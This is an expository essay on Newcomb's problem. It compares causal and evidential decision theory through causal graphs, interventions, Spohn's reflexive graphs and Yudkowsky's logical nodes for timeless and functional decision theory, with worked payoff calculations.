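Causal decision theorists have an ordinary explanation for the correlation. Some earlier fact about the agent influences the choice, and the predictor has found out about it. In *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* (2017), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz takes this fact to be the agent's disposition to take one box or two:

choice ← disposition → prediction

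The arrows from the choice and the prediction to the money stay as they were. Suppose that half of all players have each disposition, that players act on their disposition 99.5% of the time, and that the predictor reads it correctly 99.5% of the time. The prediction matches the choice when both follow the disposition or neither does. The probability of this is 0.995² + 0.005², or about 99%, so this graph fits the 1,000 games.

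CDT treats the agent's act as an intervention, so it deletes the arrow from the disposition to the choice. The only remaining path between the choice and the prediction runs through the money and is blocked. If we then leave out the disposition, we get the simplest graph again. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, calls this graph a decision graph, meaning that the arrows into the agent's acts have already been removed.

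The causal theorist can accept the table of past games and still leave the choice and the prediction unlinked, because the table concerns P(prediction | choice) and the decision graph concerns P(prediction | do(choice)). We could test the graph's claim by tossing a coin, after the predictor has filled the opaque box, to decide which boxes the player takes. If the common-cause graph is right, the predictor will be right about half the time in these games. None of the 1,000 recorded games was played this way, so the records are not evidence for or against this claim.

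With these numbers, the expected payoffs to the nearest thousand dollars are:

| What the agent knows about their own disposition | Formula | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | CDT | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Nothing | EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| It is to take one box | CDT or EDT | $995,000 | $996,000 |
| It is to take both boxes | CDT or EDT | $5,000 | $6,000 |

The two theories agree in the last two rows because the disposition screens off the choice from the prediction. The philosopher Ellery Eells used this fact in 1982 to argue that EDT also recommends taking both boxes. Eells reasoned that the common cause, whatever it is, can influence the act only through the agent's beliefs, desires and intention. The agent is aware of these, so the act itself provides the agent with no further evidence about the prediction.

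Stern replies in *The Chances of Choices* that the predictor may have based the forecast partly on whether the agent would follow through on an inclination. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time even about people who act against their disposition. An agent who knows they are disposed to take one box should then still expect the opaque box to be full if they take only that box and empty if they take both, so EDT again recommends taking one box. Eells's argument works only for predictors who know no more about the agent than the agent does.

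*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by Schwarz, describes the disagreement in terms of the states of the world that head the columns of a payoff table. If the states must be causally independent of the acts, the result is CDT, and we can use "full" and "empty" as the columns. If they must be probabilistically independent of the acts, the result is EDT, and we need different columns:

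| | Prediction right (99%) | Prediction wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the states are whether the prediction is right or wrong, taking both boxes is no longer better in every column. But the agent's choice then helps to cause the state, since taking both boxes makes a prediction of one box wrong. Each side can therefore accuse the other of using states that are not independent of the acts.

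### Is a choice an intervention?

In Glymour and Meek, *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), the dispute turns on which event the agent should condition on. The candidates are the act itself, such as taking one box, and an action that brings the act about. We can draw the second as a separate variable:

intervention → choice ← disposition → prediction

The choice is a collider in this graph, so the intervention and the prediction are independent as long as the agent does not already know which boxes they will take. Conditioning on intervening to take one box leaves the chance of a full box at 50%, whereas conditioning on taking one box raises it to 99%. Both calculations use EDT's formula, and the first gives CDT's answer.

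On this account, causal and evidential theorists agree about how to choose, but only the causal theorists think an intervention occurs when somebody makes a decision. Stern (2019) says in *Decision and Intervention* that Glymour and Meek do not tell agents which view to take of their own decisions.

Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) extends their proposal to stranger cases, such as decisions made with a crystal ball. Hitchcock recommends using causal graphs to state both our assumptions about a problem's causal structure and the question we are asking about it. In Newcomb's problem, "What should I expect if I learn that I took one box?" and "What would happen if something outside the graph made me take one box?" are both clear questions, but it is hard to decide which one matters to the person choosing.

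The predictor's accuracy limits how many players can be intervening. Suppose that a fraction r of players intervene, that their choices are independent of the predictions, and that half of them take one box. The predictor is then right about half of these players, so even if it is right about everyone else, its overall accuracy is only 1 − r/2. If its accuracy is 99%, at most 2% of players are intervening. As Stern observes in *The Chances of Choices*, players have no reason to think they are exceptions to the predictor's record.

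Stern also describes how a defender of taking both boxes can respond that only interventions are genuine choices, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, an agent in Newcomb's problem should be confident that they are not making a genuine choice, but should choose as if they were, because otherwise there is nothing to evaluate. This is consistent, but the agent has to ignore the possibility that they are not intervening, which has a probability of at least 98%. Someone who doesn't already favour taking both boxes will want a reason why only the remaining 2% should count.

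### Correlations that survive the intervention

An agent who is certain they are intervening may still not get CDT's answer from EDT's formula. Stern identifies two ways this can happen.

The first is that the agent may have evidence about something downstream of the choice. In one of Stern's examples, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be born underweight. Smoking and a genetic condition can both cause this, and the condition is more dangerous. If she takes up smoking, that will explain the low weight and give her less reason to suspect the condition. Her intervention is now correlated with the condition, though it does not affect it, because she already knows the birth weight, which is a collider (a common effect of both). The same would happen in Newcomb's problem if someone told the agent in advance that the payout would be exactly $1,000,000 or exactly $1,000.

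In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern handles such cases by changing how the agent updates on this kind of evidence. Stern argues that this change is principled only if we replace the usual idea of choices as interventions with one derived from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The two ideas differ only when the agent has evidence about the outcome of their choice.

The second is that the agent may be unsure which probabilities belong in the graph. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* illustrates this with two hypotheses that we can adapt to Newcomb's problem. Under H₁, interveners take one box with probability 0.9, and the opaque box is full with probability 0.9. Under H₂, both probabilities are 0.1. The agent considers the two hypotheses equally likely. Under each hypothesis, the intervention is independent of the box's contents.

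Now the agent conditions on intervening to take one box:

1. This is nine times as likely on H₁ as on H₂, so the probability of H₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.9.
2. The probability that the box is full becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.
3. By the same reasoning, intervening to take both boxes makes the probability 0.18.

EDT's formula gives an expected payoff of $820,000 for taking one box and $181,000 for taking both. The intervention and the box's contents are correlated in the agent's beliefs, even though the agent is certain that the intervention has no effect on the contents and that the two are independent under whichever hypothesis is true.

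Stern's interventionist decision theory avoids this problem by calculating a separate expected utility on each causal hypothesis K, then averaging:

EU(a) = Σ_K P(K) Σₓ u(x) P(x | do(a), K)

The weights P(K) are the agent's probabilities before considering any act, so the act can no longer be evidence for a hypothesis. In the example, taking one box is worth $900,000 on H₁ and $100,000 on H₂, which averages $500,000. Taking both boxes is worth $901,000 on H₁ and $101,000 on H₂, which averages $501,000.

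*The Chances of Choices* offers another remedy. Stern proposes that the objective chances immediately before a genuine choice do not favour any option. Interveners would then take one box with probability 0.5 on both H₁ and H₂, so the choice would no longer be evidence for either. Stern does not claim to have established that genuine choices are like this. The proposal also makes it even harder for players to believe that they face a genuine choice, because the predictor's 99% accuracy is good evidence that the chances do favour one option.

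### Can the agent's act be an error term?

Schwarz has two further objections to treating acts as interventions. Both concern what could play the part of the intervention in the graph.

An intervention needs some influence on the choice that is independent of the disposition. In our numerical example one is possible, because players occasionally act against their disposition. But the accuracy would also be 99% if players always acted on their disposition and the predictor read it correctly 99% of the time. The only error term would then be on the prediction, so nothing would vary the choice independently of the disposition, and the agent would have no intervention to condition on. Schwarz does not think this would deprive the agent of a real choice. Robots may have no such freedom from their causes, and they still face decisions.

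Suppose instead that the choice does have an error term, consisting of random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles. These fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense, since they move the hand independently of the disposition. But an agent who conditions on such a fluctuation is asking what to expect if their muscles twitch towards one box. The twitch is not something the agent does, and it does not depend on what the agent wants.

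Schwarz at first thought Stern's formula made interventions unnecessary, but reports in *IDT again* that a conversation with Stern revealed a problem. The idea was to use one causal hypothesis on which the opaque box is certainly full and another on which it is certainly empty. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more on either hypothesis, even if we condition on the ordinary act. But if the box is certain to be full, the prediction makes no difference to what it contains, so minimality would require us to delete the arrow from the prediction to the box.

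To keep that arrow, we have to put both possibilities into a single causal hypothesis, which leaves only one K in Stern's formula. The theory's recommendation then depends again on whether the act is an intervention. Schwarz thinks the act "can hardly be an error term", because the agent should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever they decide. If he is right, even Stern's theory recommends acting on the correlation.

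The objection is strong against identifying the agent's choice with an event outside the graph. It is weaker against the do-operator, which deletes arrows and does not require such an event. Even if the disposition fully determines the choice, P(full | do(one box)) is still 50% in our example. Stern notes that we can understand this quantity as a special kind of supposition instead of an ordinary conditional probability, although Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that we can also regard it as a kind of conditional probability. Either way, it doesn't follow from the quantity being well defined that an agent ought to use it. The causal theorist still needs the original argument that the box's contents are already fixed and taking the extra $1,000 cannot change them.

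### Keeping the evidence and dropping the influence

Cutting the arrow into a choice also discards the evidence the choice gives about its causes, which an agent sometimes needs. *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, an online discussion, considers an example from the philosopher Andy Egan. A rare gene makes people smoke and makes smokers vulnerable to cancer. Susan would slightly prefer to smoke. We can suppose that 1% of people have the gene, that 99% of those who choose to smoke have it, and that smoking causes cancer in 80% of people with the gene and in nobody without it.

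If Susan treats her act as an intervention, her chance of having the gene stays at 1%, so she puts the chance that smoking gives her cancer at 0.8%. She may think the pleasure is worth that risk. But among people who choose to smoke, the chance is about 79%.

One participant in the discussion points out that epidemiologists usually handle this by estimating a treatment's effect on the people who would naturally take it. For Susan, this means comparing what happens to natural smokers when they smoke with what would happen to the same people if they did not. This calculation uses the choice as evidence about the gene, but measures only the causal effect of smoking.

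We can do the same calculation for Newcomb's problem. Among players who naturally take one box, the opaque box is full 99% of the time. They receive $990,000 on average, and would have averaged $991,000 if something had made them take both boxes. So a causal theorist can use all the evidence in the record about the box's contents and still recommend taking both. The two sides disagree about whether the agent may compare two acts while holding the prediction fixed, so they cannot settle their dispute by giving the correlation more weight as evidence.

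### Spohn's reflexive graphs

Spohn defended taking both boxes for decades before concluding that a causal decision theorist should take one. His argument begins with an ordinary decision graph:

1. The graph is meant to help an agent choose an act, so it should not contain probabilities for the acts still under consideration.
2. A variable with parents needs a probability for each of its values given those parents. Acts therefore have no parents.
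3. By the Markov condition, everything that an act does not affect is independent of it.
4. The choice does not affect the prediction, so the two are independent, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

In such a graph, causal independence entails probabilistic independence. Spohn regards this as characteristic of CDT, and he thinks the reasoning is correct as far as it goes. But he doubts that the first step covers everything an agent can think about. People predict their own acts, such as brushing their teeth before bed, and they can also ask what causes them.

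Spohn therefore adds a variable for the agent's decision situation, the beliefs and desires that lead to an intention, and calls the result a reflexive decision graph. In this graph, each act's only parent is the decision that produces it. A decision can also have other effects, because people's faces and gestures reveal their intentions.

The toxin puzzle, devised by the philosopher Gregory Kavka in 1983, shows why these other effects matter. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, they intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make them ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and the reward does not depend on whether they drink. At noon there is no reason to drink, which seems to make it impossible to form the intention beforehand. In Spohn's graph, a decision made before midnight causes both the scan result and the drinking:

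scan ← decision → drinking

Someone choosing between these decisions should decide to drink, because the $10,000 outweighs a few hours of illness. Spohn counts refusing to reconsider at noon as part of being decided.

He proposes a graph of the same shape for Newcomb's problem:

prediction ← decision → choice

If the predictor detects the decision 99% of the time and the agent carries it out, the expected payoff is $990,000 for deciding to take one box and $11,000 for deciding to take both. Every arrow here represents ordinary causation, so CDT recommends deciding to take one box.

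Spohn's graph closely resembles the one Eells used to defend taking both boxes, in which an earlier fact separately causes the prediction and the decision. Spohn uses smoking to illustrate how the two graphs differ. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and lung cancer, someone who wants to smoke may as well do so, since resisting would not remove the gene. If the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke.

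To relate his new graph to the ordinary one, Spohn removes the decision variable. That variable is a common cause of the choice and the prediction, so they remain correlated without it, and the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. The arrow would normally run forward in time, from the prediction to the choice. But a decision graph deletes arrows into acts, so the connection would disappear. If the prediction had been made after the choice, the arrow would have run from the choice to the prediction, and the graph would have kept it.

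Spohn thinks this difference in timing should not matter, because the decision is a common cause in both cases. He therefore draws the arrow from the choice to the prediction, and calls it a "shadow arrow" because it stands for a hidden common cause rather than backward causation.

The argument depends on when the agent decides. In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for a decision before the scan, but in Newcomb's problem the agent may first hear about the boxes after the predictor has filled them. An arrow from that later decision to the prediction would run backwards in time, which Spohn does not allow. He suggests that a rational agent was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people already believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

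Most causal theorists could accept his calculation for an agent who can still influence the prediction. An agent who commits to one box before the predictor makes a forecast causes the million to be there. These theorists would deny that the calculation applies to an agent who is still undecided when the boxes are full. If that agent's deliberation can go either way, it happens too late to be the cause that the predictor detected. If an earlier commitment has already settled the choice, the agent is learning what they will do, and it is less clear what a decision theory can still recommend. Yudkowsky tries to avoid this timing problem by using a node for the output of a computation.

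### An arrow from the choice back to the prediction

Some people take the backward arrow literally. One participant in *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* argues that a perfect predictor makes it correct. Suppose the predictor relies on some earlier fact about the agent. Either this fact must always match the choice, in which case it is the choice under another name, or the agent could fool the predictor, who is then not perfect. The participant concludes that the graph should have an arrow from the choice to the contents of the box, which makes the answer obvious.

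Another participant replies with a fully deterministic case in which the predictor recorded the position of every atom a million years ago and calculated what would happen. That arrangement of atoms led to both the prediction and the agent's choice, by separate routes. The prediction and the choice always match, but they are still different variables, and neither causes the other.

They also discuss what would happen if somebody took control of the agent after the boxes were filled and forced them to take both. If the predictor had expected the agent to take one box and could not have foreseen the takeover, the million would still be there. It would not be there if an arrow literally ran backward from the choice to the prediction. The first participant objects that a perfect predictor would have foreseen the takeover. But then the takeover had causes that the predictor knew about, so it was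 not an intervention from outside the graph.

We can compare the four graphs by what they imply about the past games, and about games in which a coin chooses after the boxes are full:

| How the choice and prediction are connected | Correct predictions of one box in past games | Accuracy when a coin chooses | CDT's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 25% | 50% | Both boxes |
| Earlier disposition causes both | 49.5% | 50% | Both boxes |
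| Decision causes both (Spohn) | 49.5% | 50% | One box |
| Choice causes prediction | 49.5% | 99% | One box |

The last three graphs fit the past games equally well, just as an unrecorded coin and a copying witness could each explain the same pair of reports. To tell the literal backward arrow from the others, we would need to know what happened when somebody imposed the choice. Nozick's story includes no such cases, and in it the predictor acts first.

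If the predictor would match the choice even when an outsider settled it by tossing a coin, however they tossed it, it would be natural to draw a backward arrow from the choice to the prediction, and CDT would recommend taking one box. But this is close to the version in which the predictor watches the choice before filling the box, and nobody disputed the answer to that version. A high success rate alone does not justify the arrow.

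A graph of the past games must connect the choice and the prediction in some way to account for the record. An analyst who rejects every common cause and an arrow in either direction must either give up the Markov condition for this case or use a non-causal link.

### What causality means to an evidential theorist

EDT has no do-operator, so an evidential theorist needs some other account of when to leave an arrow out. The AI researcher Paul Christiano offers one in *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*. In his view, a causal graph matters to a decision only because of the statistical relationships it implies, and the reason those relationships hold does not affect what to do.

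Christiano argues that EDT and CDT agree under two conditions, given a causal graph that includes the process that produces the agent's choice. First, the agent's beliefs must satisfy the independences that the graph implies. Second, the agent must condition on choosing an act after receiving particular inputs, which are the choice's parents in the graph, instead of on the act alone.

Knowing all the parents, z, blocks every back-door path, so the only correlations left between the choice and later events come from the choice's effects:

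P(y | x, z) = P(y | do(x), z)

In our version of Newcomb's problem, the disposition is the choice's only recorded parent. As in Eells's argument, an agent who knows the disposition can leave the choice and the prediction unlinked without deleting an arrow. Without that knowledge, the agent would have to delete an arrow to leave them unlinked.

In a later comment, Christiano calls part of the post "wrong or at least badly incomplete" because agents may be unable to observe some inputs to their own decisions. The post had suggested that agents could get the same result by ignoring any correlation that runs through those inputs, but they have no reason to ignore one that depends on something they do not know. Christiano still thinks the account is right about ordinary cases, but accepts that this problem is central to the philosophical dispute.

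A reader also pointed out that A → B → C and A ← B ← C imply the same independences, so an evidential theorist cannot tell them apart. Christiano replied that the graphs differ once we add the agent's decision. If the decision affects A, it is relevant to C in decision → A → B → C but not in decision → A ← B ← C. This test helps only with variables the agent can influence, and only if the agent already has beliefs about how the decision is related to them.

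Another reader objected that knowing which variables are the parents of a choice is itself causal knowledge. Defenders answered that every decision theory must let agents know the inputs to their own reasoning. Vassend (2022) argues more generally that some common decisions require causal information, and that even sophisticated versions of EDT cannot adequately model its role.

Christiano expects EDT and CDT to disagree when another system reasons accurately about the agent's decision, or when two agents are identical. In these cases, an evidential theorist may describe a logical fact about the decision as "causing" the physical facts that match it. On this view, an agent who knows every physical input to their choice may still be uncertain what they will choose, because they have not finished working it out.

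## Why would the output of a computation need a node of its own?

Someone can know everything that goes into a computation without knowing what comes out. Most people understand every symbol in 678 × 987, but they can't say what it equals until they work it out. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows.

Yudkowsky argues that a causal graph sometimes needs a variable for the unknown result of a computation. Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, calls this variable a logical node. It represents the modeler's uncertainty about a particular logical fact. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) recommends choosing as if one were setting the logical node for one's own decision. The argument for including the node comes before this recommendation and relies on the Markov condition, not on any claim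 about how to choose.

### Two dice and a sealed number

Yudkowsky begins with a physical example. We roll one die on Neptune and another in Mongolia, then add the same sealed number to each roll to get two sums. Suppose the sealed number is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6.

If we leave the sealed number out of the graph, each die has an arrow to its own sum and no path connects the two sums. The graph therefore implies that the sums are independent. Each sum is 12 with probability 1/36, so if they were independent, both would be 12 with probability 1/1296. But both are 12 whenever the sealed number and the two dice are all 6, which has probability 1/216. Anyone who hears that the sum on Neptune is 12 can infer that the sealed number is 6, and should raise the probability of a 12 in Mongolia from 1/36 to 1/6.

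Adding the sealed number n as a parent of both sums, s₁ and s₂, gives the right probabilities:

P(n, s₁, s₂) = P(n) P(s₁|n) P(s₂|n)

Once we open the envelope and find a 6, the chance of a 12 in Mongolia is 1/6 whatever happened on Neptune. The sealed number screens off the sums from each other, so the Markov condition holds again.

### Two calculators and one product

Suppose someone sets two distant calculators to compute 678 × 987. A bettor has inspected both machines completely and knows that they work. The bettor has not done the multiplication, but has narrowed the answer down to 669186 or 669168 and considers these equally likely.

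The calculators may have a common physical cause, such as the factory that made them. We can draw an arrow from the factory, f, to the physical state of each machine, s₁ and s₂, and from each state to that machine's display, d₁ and d₂. Altair shows that this does not help:

1. The graph gives P(d₁, d₂, s₁, s₂) = Σ_f P(f) P(s₁|f) P(s₂|f) P(d₁|s₁) P(d₂|s₂).
2. The last two terms do not contain f, so we can move them outside the sum. What remains inside adds up to P(s₁, s₂).
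3. Dividing both sides by P(s₁, s₂) gives P(d₁, d₂ | s₁, s₂) = P(d₁|s₁) P(d₂|s₂).

The bettor knows both states, so the displays are independent according to this graph. Adding more of the calculators' shared history to the graph would not change this, because that history could affect the displays only through states the bettor has already observed.

A logical node L for the product gives a different result:

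P(d₁, d₂) = Σ_L P(L) P(d₁|L) P(d₂|L)

If L is 669186, both displays show 669186, and if L is 669168, neither does. The probability that both show 669186 is therefore 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 0 = 0.5.

| First display | Second display | Physical causes only | With the logical node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669186 | 669186 | 25% | 50% |
| 669186 | 669168 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669186 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669168 | 25% | 50% |

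A bet shows what is wrong with the third column. Someone who believes it should be willing to sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the displays match. Two working calculators always match, so the seller is certain to lose 50 cents. The buyer can tell this without knowing what 678 × 987 is. Someone who believes the last column would charge $1 for the same ticket and lose nothing.

*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a 2009 forum post by Yudkowsky, contrasts two calculators with two sealed envelopes. Suppose someone puts copies of a letter in two envelopes and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. The envelopes' contents are correlated for anyone who has not read the letter, but reading it before it leaves Earth removes the uncertainty about both. If two calculators are sent instead, we can examine everything that leaves Earth and still have correlated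 uncertainty about their displays.

Altair's own example also removes most of the shared history. Mayan engineers build a multiplying machine out of cords and pegs, while cartographers in Song Dynasty China automate an abacus. Both groups enter 758439 and 990452, though their civilisations have had no contact for thousands of years. If we learn that the third digit of the Chinese answer is odd, we should be practically certain that the Mayan one is too. A graph with no path between the machines leaves the probability that the Mayan digit is odd at one half.

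### Is the node more than a label for the correlation?

Someone can tamper with one calculator's display without changing the other's, so the displays are separate variables with no arrow between them. The only remaining way to account for their correlation in the graph is to add a common cause.

We saw earlier that an analyst can always restore the Markov condition by adding a variable that copies one of the correlated variables. The logical node is more informative than a copy because the bettor can learn its value without looking at either display. For instance, the last digits of 678 and 987 multiply to 56, so the product must end in 6, which means it is 669186. The bettor can then predict both displays without any new information about the machines.

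The node also responds to unreliable evidence as an ordinary common cause would. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, another of Yudkowsky's forum posts, three calculators with slightly random transistors compute 123 × 456. Two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086. Suppose we thought these answers equally likely beforehand, and each calculator shows the right one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The probability that the product is 56,088 is then:

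(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.9

A fourth calculator should show 56,088 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. We got the same figure for a witness to a coin toss after we had heard one other witness, because the product plays the same role here as the coin did there.

Unlike the coin, the node for the product is not a physical cause of anything, according to Yudkowsky. The circuits and the key presses are enough to produce each display, so a complete list of physical causes need not include the number 669186. An arrow from the node to a display means that the bettor's beliefs about the display should depend on their beliefs about the product.

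### Andy and his simulation

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an agent called Andy. Someone copies Andy's complete initial state and runs the copy as a simulation. Andy later makes the same choice as the simulation. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor can use the simulation to decide whether to fill the opaque box.

Suppose an observer knows Andy's initial state down to the last detail, but has not worked out what he will do and considers both choices equally likely. The physical graph is a fork:

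simulation's choice ← initial state → Andy's choice

The observer knows the initial state, so this graph implies that the simulation's choice is no guide to Andy's. The observer would then expect the two choices to differ half the time. That is the same mistake as expecting two working calculators to disagree. To correct it, we need a node for the output of the computation that both of them carry out:

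initial state → output → simulation's choice, with output → Andy's choice

This raises a difficulty for Eells's argument that EDT recommends taking both boxes. It relies on the agent already knowing about a disposition that screens off the choice from the prediction. If Andy's "disposition" means that he will take one box, then knowing it amounts to knowing the output, and the choice gives no further evidence. If it means the beliefs and desires that lead to the choice, Andy could know all of them and still not know what he will choose. The choice would then still be evidence about the simulation.

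The second sense of disposition is enough for other cases. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* points out that if a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, an agent who has noticed the liking learns nothing more about the gene by deciding to smoke. A simulation differs because it carries the reasoning through to its conclusion.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) bases a successor to TDT on this contrast. It says that the behaviour of two physical systems "subjunctively depends" on a function if both compute it, and it distinguishes this relation from causation and from mere statistical correlation. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent stands in this relation to the agent, but a gene or a tumour does not. The model need not be perfect. If one calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, we can be fairly sure that another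 will too, even though a cosmic ray might have struck its circuits.

### From the story to the graph

Yudkowsky thinks that the usual description of Newcomb's problem is enough to settle the shape of the graph. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* lists what we learn from the description, and each premise corresponds to a feature of the graph:

| Premise | Feature of the graph |
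|---|---|
| The choice is correlated with whether the opaque box is full. | An open path connects the choice and the box. |
| The predictor fills the box before the agent chooses. | No arrow runs from the choice to the box. |
| The predictor's act does not directly influence the agent. | No arrow runs from the box to the choice. |
| The agent has inspected their own psychology or program and found nothing that screens off the correlation. | The choice and the box have a common ancestor that the agent has not observed. |
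| The agent's computation is the only direct ancestor of its output. | One arrow enters the node for the output, and it comes from the computation. |

The resulting graph has the agent's known computation at the top, with an arrow to its unknown output. The output has one arrow to the agent's choice and another to the predictor's decision about the box. We assume that the choice and the decision both depend on this same output, which is harder to establish when the predictor doesn't use an exact copy.

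The first three premises are part of Nozick's story, but the fourth is not. Nozick's agent knows about the predictor's record but has not fully inspected their own mind. An ordinary disposition that the agent is unsure about can therefore explain the whole correlation, so a graph of the original problem does not need a logical node. The node becomes necessary only once the agent knows so much about the physical causes that none of them can account for the remaining correlation.

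Even with the fourth premise, the agent could have overlooked something physical. Suppose the agent tends to take both boxes in hot weather, and the predictor relies on a weather forecast. An agent who overlooked the temperature would find that nothing they had inspected screened off the correlation, but the missing common ancestor would be physical. Yudkowsky invites readers to suggest other graphs that fit the same facts. He says that we can interpret the unobserved ancestor as the output of the computation, and adds "(must?)".

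Yudkowsky also suggests making the problem clearer by letting the agent be a computer program and giving the predictor a copy of its source code and a faster computer. We then know that the predictor learns the choice by running the program, so there is little room for another explanation. The argument is most convincing in this version and weakens as the agent knows less about itself or about how the predictor works.

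### Does the Markov condition apply to someone who hasn't done the sum?

Yudkowsky grants that a logically omniscient reasoner, who knows everything that follows from what they know, would not need the extra node. Such a reasoner would be certain that both displays show 669186. Events with probability 1 are always independent, since 1 × 1 = 1, so the graph of physical causes alone would satisfy the Markov condition.

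The graph of physical causes also satisfies the condition when probabilities are frequencies; only the bettor's degrees of belief violate it. If we set up 1,000 pairs of working calculators in the same way, every display will show 669186. The states of the machines determine what they display, so once we fix those states, there are no correlations left to explain. Entangled photons are different, because their results may be correlated even after we take account of all their causes.

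Pearl and Verma's usual proof of the condition assumes that once we know a variable's parents, we are uncertain about the variable only because of its error term. This requires that we can calculate what the parents imply. The bettor knows the calculator's state and which function it computes, but has not worked out the function's value. This unknown value acts like an additional error term. Both calculators apply the same function to the same numbers, so their additional error terms are identical, and the proof no longer applies because it requires independent ones.

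Adding the logical node fixes this in the same way that adding the season fixes a graph of rain and sprinklers. This seems to be the best argument for including the node. An analyst who would add a variable when ordinary error terms are correlated has the same reason to add one here.

However, the bettor could keep the correlation and give up the Markov condition. They could write down the four probabilities from the last column of the table and use them to bet, without drawing a graph. Yudkowsky says we need the node if we want to preserve the rules of causal graphs, which leaves open whether we should preserve them.

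The reasons for giving the output its own node are mostly practical. Suppose ten unreliable calculators each show one of two answers. Without any independence assumptions, we need 1,023 numbers to specify the joint distribution of their displays. With the logical node we need 21, one for the product and two for each display. The graph also lets us work out what happens if someone tampers with a display. These are good reasons to organise our beliefs this way, but they don't show that a limited reasoner who does otherwise is irrational.

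Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so a bettor who considers both products equally likely is breaking a rule. Someone who has done the multiplication could sell this bettor a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if the answer is 669168, knowing that the ticket will lose. Breaking the rule seems forgivable, because nobody can work out everything in advance. But theorems about ideal probabilities, including those about graphs, may not apply to the bettor's probabilities.

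Logical uncertainty fits causal graphs poorly in other ways too. Yudkowsky admits that Bayesian networks are not well suited to representing mathematical proof. For example, 678 × 987 = 669186 implies that 669186 ÷ 987 = 678, and the second equation implies the first, so it is hard to say which should be the parent of the other. We could settle that question for rain and wet pavements by seeding the clouds or pouring a bucket of water on the pavement, but we can't intervene on arithmetic in the same way.

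A missing arrow also means less between logical nodes. Suppose a third calculator computes 339 × 1974. The bettor sees no connection with 678 × 987, so they draw a separate node for it and leave the two unlinked. They then notice that 339 is half of 678 and 1974 is twice 987, so the two products are equal. The bettor has to redraw the graph, even though they have observed nothing new about the world. Their missing arrow recorded only that they had not yet noticed a relationship, whereas leaving out an arrow between rain and the sprinkler makes a claim about the weather and the plumbing.

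### Can Andy control what he is computing?

So far the node has helped an observer make predictions. TDT also requires the agent to treat the node as the thing they control, and Yudkowsky says repeatedly that using these graphs does not commit anyone to this rule.

We can see why by applying the do-operator at two different places in the same graph. Suppose Andy always acts on the output of his computation, the prediction matches that output 99% of the time, and both outputs are equally likely beforehand. Andy can calculate the consequences of setting his physical choice, as CDT recommends, or of setting the output, as TDT recommends:

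| What Andy treats as set | Payoff for one box | Payoff for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| His physical choice | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| The output of his computation | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Setting the physical choice deletes the arrow from the output to the choice, so the chance that the opaque box is full stays at 50%. Setting the output leaves both of its outgoing arrows in place, so the prediction changes along with the choice. We drew the node to satisfy the Markov condition, but that condition doesn't determine which of these two calculations Andy should use.

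A causal decision theorist can accept the node and still take both boxes, because they can use the correlation as evidence about what is in the opaque box without treating it as a reason to take only that box.

Yudkowsky replies that CDT reaches its answer through a bad prediction. Midway through the calculation, the agent supposes that they will take both boxes and that the box still has a 50% chance of being full. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* calls the calculation "wrong" for the same reason in the case of the smoking gene, even though CDT gives the right advice there. This is a fair criticism of an agent who expects a 50% chance of the million while taking both boxes, but it is less damaging to one who predicts correctly and then compares the two acts while holding the contents of the box fixed.

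The alternative has a similar problem. If Andy's program in fact leads to taking both boxes, then the same program with the same inputs cannot logically lead to taking one. When he supposes that it does, he is supposing something inconsistent, though he doesn't yet know it. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* acknowledges this by describing the agent's uncertainty as ranging over "(impossible) possible worlds". Woodward requires that an intervention be able to set each variable to any of its values. This also rules out the logical node, because although people can tamper with either calculator's display, nobody can make 678 × 987 equal 669168.

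Reasoning from an impossible supposition requires rules about what follows from it. Suppose an agent knows that it always chooses the best act and that one act is worth 7, and is considering another that is worth 6. It might reason that if it chose the second act, that act would have to be worth at least 7, which is false. Yudkowsky uses this example to explain why TDT intervenes on the output instead of drawing every logical conclusion from it. The intervention deletes the arrows into the output, so the agent cannot reason backwards from the choice to the values that produced it. This avoids the contradiction, but it assumes that we may treat the output as something to set.

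*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes functional decision theory as a version of CDT that chooses a decision rule instead of an act and uses a logical notion of causality. The theory needs a model that gives the results of interventions on the decision rule. Correlations alone do not supply this model, for which "something like a formal theory of logical causality would be needed." We can often find out what an intervention on a physical variable would do by carrying it out, but no experiment could give a computation a different output while leaving the computation the same.

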